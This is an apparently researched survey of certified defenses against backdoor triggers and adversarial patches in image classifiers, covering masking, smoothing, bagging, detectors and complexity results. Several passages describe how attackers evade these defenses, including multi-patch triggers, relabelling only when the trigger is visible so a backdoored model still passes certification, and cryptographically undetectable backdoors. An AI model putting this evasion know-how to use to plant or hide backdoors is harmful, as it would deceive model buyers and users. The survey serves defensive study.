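Sun and colleagues attribute the failure of plain double masking to stray labels, which are neither the true label nor the attacker's. Suppose one mask hides the trigger on a stop sign, and the model predicts "stop". One of the second masks then also hides the word on the sign, and the model predicts "yield". That one prediction makes the defense discard "stop". Most first-round masks leave the small trigger visible, so the majority label is the attacker's, "speed limit", and the defense returns it.

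The second round is hard to pass even for a good classifier. If each of the 35 additional masks independently had a 98% chance of leaving the right label unchanged, all 35 would leave it unchanged only 49% of the time.

The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the clean sign never had a certificate. Once a mask hides the trigger, the attacked and clean signs are identical, so the same pair of masks would also make the model answer "yield" on the clean sign, which therefore fails the two-mask check.

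Sun and colleagues did not measure certified accuracy in this experiment, but the same reasoning gives an upper limit. If the masks were large enough to cover these small triggers, the defense must have restored the true label of every certified image, so certified accuracy was at most about 44% for the CIFAR-10 models and 10% for the traffic-sign models.

Those limits are not unusual for models without a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues tested the defense on CIFAR-10 with an untampered ResNet that had not trained on images with missing pieces, and measured 94.3% clean accuracy and 39.4% certified accuracy. Training with such images raised certified accuracy to 78.8%. Saxena and colleagues' normally trained traffic-sign models were also well below the 10% limit.

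Sun and colleagues do not mention training their models on masked images, so ordinary sensitivity to masks could explain most of the failure. The comparison is only approximate, because the experiments used different networks and patch sizes. These results also can't rule out that a backdoor makes a model more sensitive to masks.

Training on masked images would probably help a backdoored model too, but it could have side effects. If the user trains on poisoned data, the masks will sometimes hide the trigger but leave the attacker's label, so the model would be trained on some apparently normal stop signs labeled "speed limit". An attacker who controls the training can avoid this by changing the label only when the trigger is visible. He could then sell a model with both a high certified accuracy and a working backdoor. Double masking would protect the buyer from small triggers, so the attacker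 would have to use a larger one.

The majority variant avoids the problem of stray labels, but it probably loses clean accuracy because clean and attacked images can produce the same pattern of labels. For example, when a mask hides the word on a clean stop sign, the model may predict "yield" and keep predicting it under most second masks. A majority vote then accepts "yield". Plain double masking rejects "yield" if even one second mask changes the label, and then returns "stop", the majority label from the first round.

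A majority vote in the second round would also lose the guarantee, even for a model with two-mask correctness. If the first mask leaves a sliver of the trigger visible, the model might output "yield" with 35 of the 36 second masks and "stop" only with the one that hides the sliver. Plain double masking rejects "yield" because of that one "stop", but a majority vote accepts it.

### Triggers that no single mask can hide

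Sun and colleagues also tested a trigger made of four small checkerboards, one in each corner of the image. On traffic signs, its success rate was 94.7% without a defense, 99.9% with plain double masking and 94.0% with the majority variant. Two masks can hide at most two checkerboards, and the other two are apparently enough to activate the backdoor. The masks may also have helped the attacker by hiding parts of the real sign.

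A defender who knew about the corners could solve this by adding one mask made of four small squares. The set would then have 37 masks and 703 combinations to check, and the theorem would apply again. But the attacker keeps the trigger's shape secret. To allow for any four small patches, the defender would have to check every combination of up to eight masks, which is about 41 million per image. Eight of the standard masks can hide 65% of the picture, so few images would pass.

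Another attack gives each image its own trigger, a coloured curve or shape that often consists of several fragments. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 73.8% of the time against plain double masking and 26.3% against the majority variant. The certificate covers any trigger content, so it allows for the changing appearance, but the fragments can be too far apart for one mask to cover. The autoencoder reduced the attack success rate to 13.0% and recovered the true label for 80.0% of attacked images, compared with 55.8% for the better version of Februus.

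Simple methods can work well when they suit the trigger. A slight blur recovered 92.3% of CIFAR-10 images with checkerboard triggers in the corner, because that trigger depends on fine detail. The same blur had almost no effect on the icon triggers in the face pictures.

### Certified accuracy on backdoored models

No published work appears to have measured certified accuracy on models with a deliberately planted backdoor. The closest result is from *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), which found almost no certified robustness against triggers that occur naturally in untampered models.

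The more recent *Beyond Small Patches* and *SemPurify* (2026) each compare several defenses that work without access to the model's internals, but neither includes double masking. *SemPurify* does include the masked autoencoder, which is still a common baseline.

The autoencoder works well on classifiers, but not always on other models. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested it on models that describe images. Against a patch trigger, the autoencoder lowered the attack success rate from 99.2% to 27.0% on one photo dataset, but only from 99.6% to 62.5% on another.

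Measuring a backdoored classifier's certified accuracy on 2,000 images would take about six hours on one graphics card. Checking every image under 666 combinations of masks takes about 1.3 million runs of the model, and Xiang and colleagues measured 17 milliseconds per run for a vision transformer. Training the same network with and without a backdoor, and with and without masked images, would show how much of the failure is due to the backdoor itself.

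## What has been proved about backdoor attacks?

Researchers have published proofs about backdoors since 2020, though many people believe that certificates exist only for adversarial patches. The existing backdoor guarantees apply only to faint triggers, a few poisoned examples, or both, so Abbasi and colleagues still had reason to call certified defenses a gap in 2025.

Most of these proofs guarantee that the predicted label for a particular image stays the same if the attacker has changed only a limited part of the training data. Another proof guarantees that a test will detect a tampered model if its trigger is small and reliable enough. The first type of guarantee requires control of the training, but someone who has only a finished model can use the second.

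### Certificates that cover training

Let A(D, x) be the label that image x receives from a model trained on dataset D. In *BagFlip*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2022) define robustness to a backdoor attack as

A(D̃, x̃) = A(D, x) for every allowed D̃ and x̃.

Here D̃ is the training set after the attacker has changed up to r examples, and x̃ is the image with the trigger. The patch certificate holds for one fixed set of weights, but the backdoor certificate has to hold for every set of weights that the attacker could cause by changing the data. Trying every possible dataset is infeasible, because with 1,000 training examples and r = 10, there can be more than 10³⁰ of them.

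As with patches, each image gets its own certificate. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes it as a guaranteed minimum for how much an attacker must change the training set to alter that image's predicted label. The guarantee also helps a user whose data may already be poisoned. If the certificate covers 50 changed examples and the attacker has changed 50 or fewer, the predicted label is the same as it would have been with clean data.

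### RAB and noisy training sets

The first proofs used randomized smoothing, which researchers had developed to defend against attacks on single images. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies all of them and takes a majority vote. If an attacker has changed the image only slightly, the noisy copies are so similar to noisy copies of the original that the vote can't change much, no matter how the classifier works.

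Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, apply the same idea to whole training sets. They make up to 1,000 copies of the training set, add fresh noise to every image in each copy, train one model per copy and let the models vote. If the attacker has added a pattern δᵢ to training image i, the winning label is the same as without the patterns provided that

√( Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖² ) < (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

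The length ‖δᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and σ is the strength of the noise. The winning label gets at least a share p_A of the votes, and the runner-up gets at most p_B. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution.

For example, with pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and a 90–10 vote, the right-hand side is 0.64, which is less than the change when one greyscale pixel goes from black to white. This limit covers the patterns on all the poisoned images together, so if the attacker has poisoned 100 images, each pattern can have a length of only 0.064. A more decisive vote raises the limit a little, to about 1.2 at the 99.9% confidence level if all 1,000 models agree.

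The guarantee compares two labels for the same triggered image, one from models trained with the patterns in the data and one from models trained without them. If the trigger would fool clean models anyway, as an adversarial patch does, both labels can be wrong. The models trained without the patterns are also still trained on any labels the attacker changed. Gu and colleagues' poisoned stop signs, for example, would lose their yellow squares but keep the label "speed limit". Weber and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who changes labels could still do damage.

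The experiments used triggers with a length of 0.1, including a single pixel and a faint pattern over the whole image. On images that had fooled an undefended model, certified accuracy was 23% to 25% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR-10. It was 9% to 16% for larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, for which 200 models were trained. Measured accuracy on the attacked images was higher, at about 40% for MNIST and CIFAR-10. These experiments started from pretrained networks and used only 0.1% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images, about 60 and 50 images respectively.

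### Bagging

Bagging gives a guarantee without adding noise. The defender trains many models, each on k training examples drawn at random, and takes a majority vote. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proves that the vote resists poisoning because many of the random subsets contain no poisoned examples.

If r of the n training examples are poisoned, a sample of k is clean with probability (1 − r/n)ᵏ. In the worst case, every model that has seen a poisoned example switches from the winning label to the runner-up, and each switch reduces the lead by two votes. When the attacker replaces existing examples, the winner is therefore safe if

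p_A − p_B > 2 · ( 1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ )

MNIST has 60,000 training images. If 100 of them are poisoned and each model trains on a random sample of 100 images, about 15% of the models train on at least one poisoned image, so the winning label needs a lead of 31 percentage points in the vote. Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1% with 1,000 models in this setting. They also prove that nobody can improve the bound without assumptions about how the models learn.

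This certificate limits only the number of poisoned examples. Each one can have a bright sticker, a wrong label or both. Even a unanimous vote can't meet the condition once more than half of the samples contain a poisoned example, which for k = 100 happens at 0.69% poisoning. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the certified accuracy of bagging on MNIST dropped to zero just after 0.66%. Sun and colleagues put triggers into 10% of the training images, and at that level only 0.003% of samples would be clean. Smaller samples raise the limit, to 2.3% for k = 30, but then each model has only 30 images to learn from.

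The theorem assumes that the attacker doesn't change the test image, so researchers usually classify bagging as a defense against poisoning without triggers. But the theorem holds for any fixed image, including a stop sign that already has a yellow square on it. If the vote for that image is decisive enough, models trained on clean data would have given it the same label. The square could still mislead those models without any poisoning.

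### BagFlip

Zhang and colleagues combine bagging with random changes to pixels so that the certificate also covers the trigger in the test image. Each pixel in the sampled training images and the test image keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise takes a different value at random. The defense can also change labels at random. The certificate holds if the attacker changes at most a certain number of values in each image, however large the changes are.

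On a black-and-white picture with ρ = 0.8, a pixel that was white stays white in 80% of the noisy copies. If the attacker turns it black, it is white in 20% of them. Any noisy copy is therefore at most four times as likely under one version of the picture as under the other. A whole training set has too many possible noisy copies to compare one by one, so the proof groups them by the few counts that determine this ratio, such as how many pixels match each version. With a further approximation, the calculation for MNIST took two hours instead of 85. An earlier method would have needed about 8,000 terabytes of memory for the same calculation.

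BagFlip did much better than RAB on two-class tasks when the trigger changed one value per image. On the digits 0 and 1, BagFlip's certified accuracy was 91.9% with 3% of the training data poisoned, while RAB's fell to zero by 1.5%. On aeroplanes and birds from CIFAR-10, BagFlip certified 29.2% of images at 0.2% poisoning, and RAB certified none at any level. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes, however, Zhang and colleagues found that BagFlip could certify predictions against almost no poisoning in a backdoor attack.

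### A general framework from 2026

RAB adds noise to every training example but doesn't take samples. Bagging takes samples but assumes that a single poisoned example can completely control a model. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine the two approaches and set four separate limits on the attacker:

- the number of training examples they can change
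- how far they can change the pixels in each example
- whether they can also change its label
- how far they can change the pixels in the test image.

The attacker can replace training examples but can't add or remove any. The defender draws a sample of the examples, adds noise to its images and sometimes to its labels, trains a model on it, and adds noise to the test image before the model classifies it. The defender repeats this with thousands of models, and their votes determine the final classification.

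The proof measures how different the noisy data can look with and without the attack. The authors work through an example with Gaussian noise. A sample of k examples contains a random number s of poisoned ones. If the attacker can change each of them by a distance ε_f and the test image by ε_te, the total distance is at most √(s·ε_f² + ε_te²). The share of votes for any label can then change by at most

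τ = Σₛ Pr(s) · [ 2Φ( √(s·ε_f² + ε_te²) / 2σ ) − 1 ]

where Pr(s) is the probability that a sample contains s poisoned examples. A lead of more than 2τ survives the attack.

The MNIST-17 test uses only the digits 1 and 7, with 13,007 training images. At 2% poisoning, 260 of these are poisoned, and a sample of 100 contains two of them on average. With σ = 1 and both distances equal to 1, enough to turn one pixel from black to white, τ is 0.59. The guarantee would then require a label to lead by 118 percentage points, which is impossible because the largest possible lead is 100.

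Rose and Oprea therefore use finer measures called hockey-stick divergences. For any multiple β, these limit how far an attack can raise a label's share above β times its original share. With β = 4, the limit in this example is 32 percentage points. If 4% of the models predict the wrong digit without the attack, at most 4 × 4% + 32% = 48% can predict it with the attack, so the right digit still gets the most votes.

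In the experiment, RAB certified nothing beyond 0.5% poisoning, while the new method still had a certified accuracy of over 45% at 2%. The difference comes from sampling. RAB keeps all 260 poisoned images in every training set, and they add up to a distance of √260, or about 16. A sample with two poisoned images has a distance of only √2, or about 1.4, which takes far less noise to hide.

This took 10,000 models for the MNIST tests and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, though each model trains on a small sample. The attacker in this comparison did not change labels, unlike the one in *BadNets*. In separate tests where the attacker could change labels, adding noise to the labels beat plain bagging only on tasks with two classes. Limiting the size of the changes helps only when the limit is small. On MNIST, a limit of 2 per image gave almost the same certificates as no limit.

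### A guarantee for a downloaded model

RAB, bagging, BagFlip and the new framework all require the defender to train the models. They suit someone who has collected pictures from the internet and suspects that a few are poisoned. They don't help if the defender downloads a finished model or outsources the training, as in Gu and colleagues' main scenario, because the attacker then controls all of the training.

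*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), by a different team from PatchCleanser's, lets the attacker control the training completely. Its detector needs only the finished model and a small set of clean, labelled images, and looks for a side effect of backdoors. If a trigger is faint and still works when the image is noisy, triggered images are close to clean ones and are surrounded by a wide area in which the model predicts the attacker's label. Part of that area should reach the clean images.

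To measure this, the detector takes one image from each class, makes 1,024 noisy copies of each and records how often the model predicts each label. It then averages these frequencies over the classes, and the largest average is called the local dominant probability. With four classes and a clean model that always classifies the noisy images correctly, every label has an average of 25%. If a backdoor makes the model assign 40% of the noisy copies from the other three classes to the attacker's class, that label's average is (100 + 3 × 40) / 4 = 55%.

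The user still has to decide which values are suspicious. Xiang, Xiong and Li train up to 100 clean models on the small image set and compute the statistic for each. With 100 models, the detector raises an alarm if the suspect model's value is higher than at least 95 of theirs. This is a conformal test, which takes its threshold from examples known to be normal. Models trained on so few images sometimes have unusually high values, so the user can discard up to 20 of the highest as outliers. If all 20 are discarded, the suspect model only has to exceed 76 of the original 100. This catches more backdoors, but it raises the theoretical limit on the false alarm rate, which holds for a large number of clean models, from 5% to 24%.

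The theorem guarantees an alarm if

Δ < σ · ( Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π) )

Here Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the chosen images, s is the alarm threshold, and π is the lowest share of noisy copies on which the trigger still works. For σ = 1.14 (the noise level used for CIFAR-10), s = 0.3 and π = 0.9, the guarantee covers changes of up to about 2.1.

For each of four image collections, the team tested 50 backdoored models with random triggers no longer than 0.75. The table shows the highest certified rates, in percent.

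| Images | Backdoors detected | Detection guaranteed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| House numbers | 100 | 84 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 98 | 6 |
| TinyImageNet | 72 | 40 | 10 |

The buyer doesn't know the trigger, so she can't calculate whether the guarantee applies to her model. If the detector finds nothing, any single-trigger backdoor in the model must have a trigger that is too large or too sensitive to noise for the theorem to cover. This doesn't prove that the model has no trigger. The work doesn't cover models with several triggers or target labels, and the detector also misses some subtle triggers that differ for every image.

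### Why visible stickers rarely qualify

Even a very small sticker exceeds most of these limits. A 3 × 3 trigger on a colour image covers nine pixels with three colour values each, so it can change 27 values by up to 1, for a distance of √27, or about 5.2. The CIFAR-10 certificates of Rose and Oprea allow a distance of 0.5. A trigger within that limit could change each of the 27 values by only about 0.1 if the change were spread evenly, which makes a faint tint. A yellow square of the same size on a pure red background changes only the green values, but its distance is still 3. The 32-pixel-wide patch from the double-masking example could reach about 55 on a colour image.

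More noise would raise the limit but would also ruin the images. Even without accounting for the poisoning, certifying a distance of 5.2 for the trigger in the test image takes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.1, on pixels whose values range from 0 to 1. This assumes two classes and 1,000 models that all agree.

The detector from Xiang, Xiong and Li has the same difficulty. In the CIFAR-10 example above, a sticker with a distance of 5.2 would have to work on 99.997% of noisy copies to qualify. In tests on square triggers like those in *BadNets*, with 20 outliers discarded, the detector found 75% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models but guaranteed detection for only 25%, and it raised false alarms for 25% of clean models. On traffic signs, it found 90% and guaranteed detection for 15%. The best result was on house numbers, where it found 95% and guaranteed detection for 65%.

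Under a limit on the number of changed values, a bright sticker counts the same as a faint one. Zhang and colleagues found that allowing eight changed values per training image gave almost the same MNIST certificates as allowing any number, and that plain bagging did at least as well with limits of eight or more. A defender who trains the models can therefore get a guarantee against visible stickers in the training images, as long as very few images have them.

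The trigger in the test image remains a problem for defenses that use random noise. On black-and-white pictures with ρ = 0.8 and two classes, a trigger that inverts nine pixels can overturn the vote unless more than 99.99% of the models agree. Establishing that level of agreement with 99.9% confidence would take about 85,000 models, all voting the same way, even if the attacker had poisoned no training examples. Double masking avoids the problem because a mask removes the trigger completely, whereas random noise has to hide it while leaving the rest of the picture recognisable.

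## Why is it harder to prove that a model has no trigger?

A patch certificate guarantees that the label for one image will be right, whatever patch an attacker puts on it. Someone who has bought a model might prefer a guarantee that no pattern makes the model give every image the attacker's label. This is much harder to prove, and some backdoors are provably undetectable in practice. But a defender who only wants correct predictions doesn't need to prove that the model has no trigger.

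### Two claims side by side

Here x[p] is the image x with the pattern p pasted onto it, F is the model, and D is the model with its defense. The true label is y and the attacker's label is t. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

| | Patch certificate | No trigger |
|---|---|---|
| In words | On this image, every allowed patch leaves the label right | Every allowed pattern fails on at least one image |
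| In symbols | ∀p: D(x[p]) = y | ∀p ∃x: F(x[p]) ≠ t |
| To refute it | Find a patch that makes this label wrong | Find a pattern that gives the label t on every image |

The claim that a model has no trigger is hard even to refute, because somebody has to produce a pattern and show that it works on every image. Refuting a patch certificate takes only one patch and one run of the defended model.

A model can have no trigger even if every image is vulnerable to some pattern. Suppose there are only two images, a stop sign and a yield sign, and two patterns, a yellow square and a blue square. The yellow square makes the model answer "speed limit" only on the stop sign, and the blue square does so only on the yield sign. The model has no trigger because each pattern fails on one image.

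If every pattern fails on even one image, the model has no trigger that works on all images. Proving this needs little compute, but the claim is weak because real triggers, such as Gu and colleagues' yellow square, rarely work on every image.

### Wurm's theorem

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how hard they are in the worst case. The class P contains those that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. "Can an allowed change alter this label?" is in NP, because the change is the proof. The opposite question, "Is this label safe from every allowed change?", is in coNP, the class of questions for which every "no" has such a proof.

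*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved that, for changes of limited size, the safety question is coNP-complete for networks whose only nonlinear step is ReLU, meaning that it belongs to the class coNP and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class.

The next level up, Σ₂ᵖ, contains questions of the form "Is there a p such that, for every x, some easily checked condition holds?" This level and those above it make up the polynomial hierarchy. Most researchers believe that each level contains harder problems than the one below. If two neighbouring levels were equal, all higher levels would equal them too, and the hierarchy would collapse.

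In September 2026, Wurm proved in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding whether a trigger exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A trigger here is a way to fill a given region of the image with pixel values from a finite set so that a given ReLU network assigns the target label to every input in a set described by linear inequalities.

It is easy to see that the question belongs to this level. If someone proposes a pattern, what remains is to check that the label is t on every input, which is a coNP question like robustness certification. To show that the question is as hard as anything at this level, Wurm turns a known hard problem into a network:

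1. The hard problem has a list of m conditions on true-or-false variables, which fall into two groups, u and v. It asks whether some setting of u makes at least one condition fail, whatever v is.
2. The network receives one pixel per variable, white for true and black for false. The u pixels form the trigger region, and the v pixels are the rest of the image.
3. The network counts how many conditions hold. It outputs the target label if the count is below m − ½, which means that at least one condition has failed.

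A trigger then exists exactly when the answer to the hard problem is "yes". For example, suppose u and v are single pixels and the conditions are "u or v" and "u or not v". If u is white, both conditions hold, and the count of 2 is above 1.5. If u is black, one condition fails whatever colour v is, so the count is at most 1 and the black pixel is a trigger. Shades of grey in the rest of the image can't stop the trigger from working, because Wurm designed the network so that grey pixels never raise the count above that of the nearest black-and-white image.

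So no scanner can always get the right answer from a polynomial number of robustness checks, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The scanner also has to search through the possible triggers. This is easy for a 3 × 3 patch of black and white pixels, which has only 512 versions, but a 32 × 32 patch has about 10³⁰⁸. Not knowing the larger patch's position matters much less, since it multiplies the work by only 37,249 on a 224 × 224 image.

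### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about worst cases. Wurm's network evaluates a logical formula, and a network trained on traffic signs might be far easier to check. The theorem also concerns perfect triggers, which work on every input in the set, including noise that no camera would record.

A buyer can make the problem easier by replacing "every image" with a list of, say, 1,000 photographs. The buyer can quickly test a proposed pattern on the whole list, so the question of whether one pattern fools the model on every photograph in it is back in NP. But the answer covers only those photographs, and the buyer needs statistics to extend it to others.

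The proof also depends on pixels having a finite set of values. If a trigger pixel can have any value, an attacker can set it exactly halfway between black and white, and the network then treats both "u" and "not u" as false. A condition such as "u or not u", which holds for every black or white pixel, fails for this one. Wurm leaves open whether finding triggers with continuous values is equally hard. This may matter little for digital images, because none of the 256 brightness levels is exactly halfway, so a network that reacts more steeply around the midpoint could treat each level as black or white.

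Wurm suggests that this loophole could explain why methods like Neural Cleanse, which search over continuous values, report triggers in clean models. A simpler explanation is that clean models do respond to some patterns, as Brown and colleagues' toaster patch shows. Most such patterns would probably still work after their pixel values were rounded to 256 levels.

### Verifying small networks

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, relax the claim from every image to most images. They try to show that a finished model has no trigger of a given size that works on at least, say, 90% of images. The trigger can be anywhere, but it must be in the same place on every image.

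One method draws five random images and tries to prove that no single trigger fools all five. A trigger with a 90% success rate would fool a random set of five with a probability of about 0.9⁵ = 59%, so if one existed, the proof could succeed for at most about 41% of sets. The method repeats this with new sets and rules out such a trigger if the proof succeeds for clearly more than 41% of them. A statistical test with error rates of 1% determines when to stop. For one small network and target label, it needed 95 sets, the fewest possible with these settings. Less reliable triggers are harder to exclude because the proof must succeed for more of the sets. To exclude a trigger that works 50% of the time, it must succeed for more than 97%.

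To prove that a set of images is safe, Pham and Sun use abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges instead of single values. The pixels outside the trigger keep their values, while each trigger pixel can be anything from 0 to 1. The method then calculates limits on every neuron's output, layer by layer. If the target label's highest possible score is below another label's lowest possible score, no trigger at that position can make the model assign the target label to that image. One such image is enough to rule out that position for the whole set. Otherwise, a solver checks whether any single trigger could meet the conditions for all five images.

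These limits can be wider than the true range. If one neuron outputs a and another outputs 1 − a, their sum is always 1. The simplest form of abstract interpretation only records that each is between 0 and 1, so it allows any sum from 0 to 2. Pham and Sun's version tracks such relationships, but it still has to approximate the nonlinear steps, so it can fail to verify a model that has no trigger.

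They tested it with 3 × 3 triggers on 51 networks for MNIST, most of which had only 10 to 50 neurons in each hidden layer. For 455 of 510 combinations of network and target label, they verified that no trigger fools the network on every image in a fixed set of up to 100. This doesn't rule out triggers that work on most images but not all. A trigger that works 90% of the time would fool the network on all of 80 random images in only about 0.02% of cases.

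The statistical test gives more useful guarantees but takes longer. Pham and Sun ran it on six networks. With five images per set and a success rate of 90%, it verified three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. Running times ranged from 32 minutes to the ten-hour limit. A 3 × 3 trigger has only 676 possible positions on an MNIST image, so testing modern classifiers on photographs would take far more computation.

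They also trained 45 networks on poisoned data. The backdoor worked in 33 of them, and the search recovered the planted white square every time. But the search also found triggers for two labels in one network trained on clean data, with success rates of at least 80%. "No trigger" is therefore a stronger claim than "no backdoor". If the allowed region is large enough, many clean models probably do have a trigger, so no method can prove that they don't.

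### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Wurm's theorem does not rule out a scanner that works on nearly every model people use. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a different kind of limit. For certain networks with one hidden layer, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor so that no efficient algorithm can tell the model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and training data. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can slightly alter any input to change its classification. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including some that modern cryptography relies on.

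Neither result implies the other. The cryptographic result from Goldwasser and colleagues rules out every efficient detector, but only for models built in particular ways. Wurm's theorem needs no cryptographic assumption, but it shows only that some networks are hard to check. Wurm asks whether a trigger exists, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether anyone can notice the tampering. Xiang, Xiong and Li showed with their detector that ordinary backdoors are often detectable.

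An undetectable backdoor can still be weak. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that for one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The paper's own method works for a class of deeper networks, and even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely tell the backdoored models from clean ones. But its key serves a different purpose, letting the owner change an input greatly while hardly changing the output.

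*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that simple data poisoning can't hide the trigger rule in this way. If information about the rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure is a method for learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover an approximate version of the rule. However, she needs examples of triggered inputs, which she is unlikely to have before an attack. The proof also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has one.

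### Correct predictions from a model that may be tampered with

A defender can remove a backdoor's effect without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. They build on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 17 + 25 can choose a random number, such as 60, and ask for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60 instead. The program returns 77 and 65, and she asks it to add those, which gives 42.

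If the errors are independent, all three answers are right 61% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes a mistake unlikely. The user never runs the program on 17 + 25, so it doesn't matter if that answer is wrong.

The team proves similar guarantees for machine learning models, whatever an attacker has done to the model. But the proofs require the true labels to follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, such as one close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and there is little reason to expect labels for photographs to follow such a rule.

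Double masking needs no such rule, because the defender can check its condition directly on labelled images. Its 666 masked images cover all possible patches, so the defender doesn't have to search through them. This doesn't contradict the coNP-completeness of robustness certification, which is about deciding, for every network and image, whether a harmful patch exists. The check leaves some cases undecided, because if an image fails, a harmful patch may or may not exist.

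As with any tampered model, the certificate applies to D and not F, so it would also hold for a cryptographically undetectable backdoor if the attacker's changes to the image fit under one mask. A single certified image of a stop sign also proves that no small trigger can make D classify every image as "speed limit", although F may have such a trigger.

Marro and Lombardi found a similar gap in difficulty between training and use. Finding weights that make a ReLU network robust on even one input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, but a defense that checks each input as it arrives avoids this harder problem.

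Protecting predictions this way has limits too. Randomized smoothing can fail if an attacker chooses a target image in advance and trains the model to misread everything close to it, because all the noisy copies then get the same wrong label. Double masking may similarly fail to correct the label if an attacker trains the model to misread one particular stop sign even without a sticker. That sign would fail the certification check, but the user would notice only if she had a labelled picture of it.

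### Triggers that cover the whole image

If the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, x[p] can stand for the image with a small change to every pixel. The two claims keep the same form, and a defender can still protect predictions without proving the model clean. But the defender needs a method other than masking to neutralise the trigger, because covering the whole pattern would also cover the whole image. Weber and colleagues, for example, use noise, but their guarantees hold only for triggers of limited magnitude.

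Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a similar defense for finished models in 2022. It averages the model's outputs over an area around each input, so nearby inputs get almost equal results, whatever the attacker has done to the model. Averaging over a wider area protects against larger changes but makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the area's width can prepare a trigger that changes the input by more than that.

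If the pattern is faint enough, we can sometimes prove a useful claim about the model itself. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) calculates how far one change shared by all images can lower a model's accuracy. Standard methods assume a separate worst change for each image, which overstates what an attacker can do. For a small MNIST network and changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, assuming a single shared change instead raised certified accuracy from 52.3% to 63.3%.

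The result can also be extended from a sample to new images. For another MNIST network, 1,000 images were enough to conclude with 90% confidence that accuracy would stay above 84.7% under any shared change of up to 6 levels per pixel. But the guarantees quickly disappear as networks and changes grow. The largest MNIST network had a certified accuracy of 0% at 8 levels. A visible sticker can change a pixel by as many as 255 levels, and at that strength the certificates no longer distinguished backdoored models from clean ones.

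Pham and Sun expect their verifier to handle triggers blended into part of an image if the user knows the blending strength. A trigger that imitates a reflection is harder to handle because the verifier would need the reflection's location. Triggers that cover the whole image would probably make the calculated limits too loose to prove anything.

Even a perfect method could not guarantee the same label under every small change. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the example of a handwritten 1 with a horizontal line added at the top. The line changes few pixels but makes the digit look like a 7, so a model that still answered "1" would be wrong.

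## Should patches and triggers share one defense?

An operator who sees a sticker on a stop sign can't tell whether it is an adversarial patch or a trigger, so a single defense against both would be useful. Defenses against the two attacks can probably share the steps that cover and repaint a region. The step that finds the region is harder to share, because a trigger can look plain and the attacker may have trained the model that the defense relies on.

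### The case for one defense

The operator can choose between two specialised defenses only if she knows whether her model contains a backdoor. She may never find out, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable in practice. She could run both defenses on every image, but that takes more computation, and if each one spoils a different 3% of the predictions on clean images, together they spoil 6%. She would also need a rule for images on which they disagree.

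Adversarial patches and backdoor patch triggers both replace a small region of the image. PatchGuard (Xiang et al.) lets the attacker put any pixels in that region, so a plain yellow square counts as a patch. A defense that handles every such patch needs no extra rule for triggers of the same size, unless it assumes that the model hasn't been tampered with.

An attacker can also use both weaknesses at once. Abbasi and colleagues describe AdvTrojan, an attack that needs both a tampered model and a perturbation calculated at the time of the attack. It can get past defenses that treat adversarial changes and backdoors as separate problems.

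Some researchers already use adversarial patches as a tool against backdoors. *GARD* (2026) defends models that learn from several types of data, such as pictures and text. It pastes a square patch p onto a clean image x and adjusts the patch to maximise

1 − sim( f(x[p]), f(x) )

where f is the model's internal description of an image and sim measures how similar two descriptions are. The method doesn't try to reconstruct the trigger. It looks for the patch that disturbs the description most, because a backdoored model may be unusually sensitive to changes in a small area. A second search spreads small changes over the whole image, to expose weaknesses that a patch would miss.

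### Triggers that nobody planted

The boundary between the two attacks is also unclear because untampered models contain patterns that act like triggers. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found 315 such patterns in 40 image classifiers and 14 language models from public sources, with at least one in every model. An earlier version of the study appeared in 2022 as *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*.

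The team used 20 known backdoor attacks as a guide to what a natural trigger might look like. For small patches, they searched for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

loss toward the target label + λ · k · (size of m / β)ᵇ

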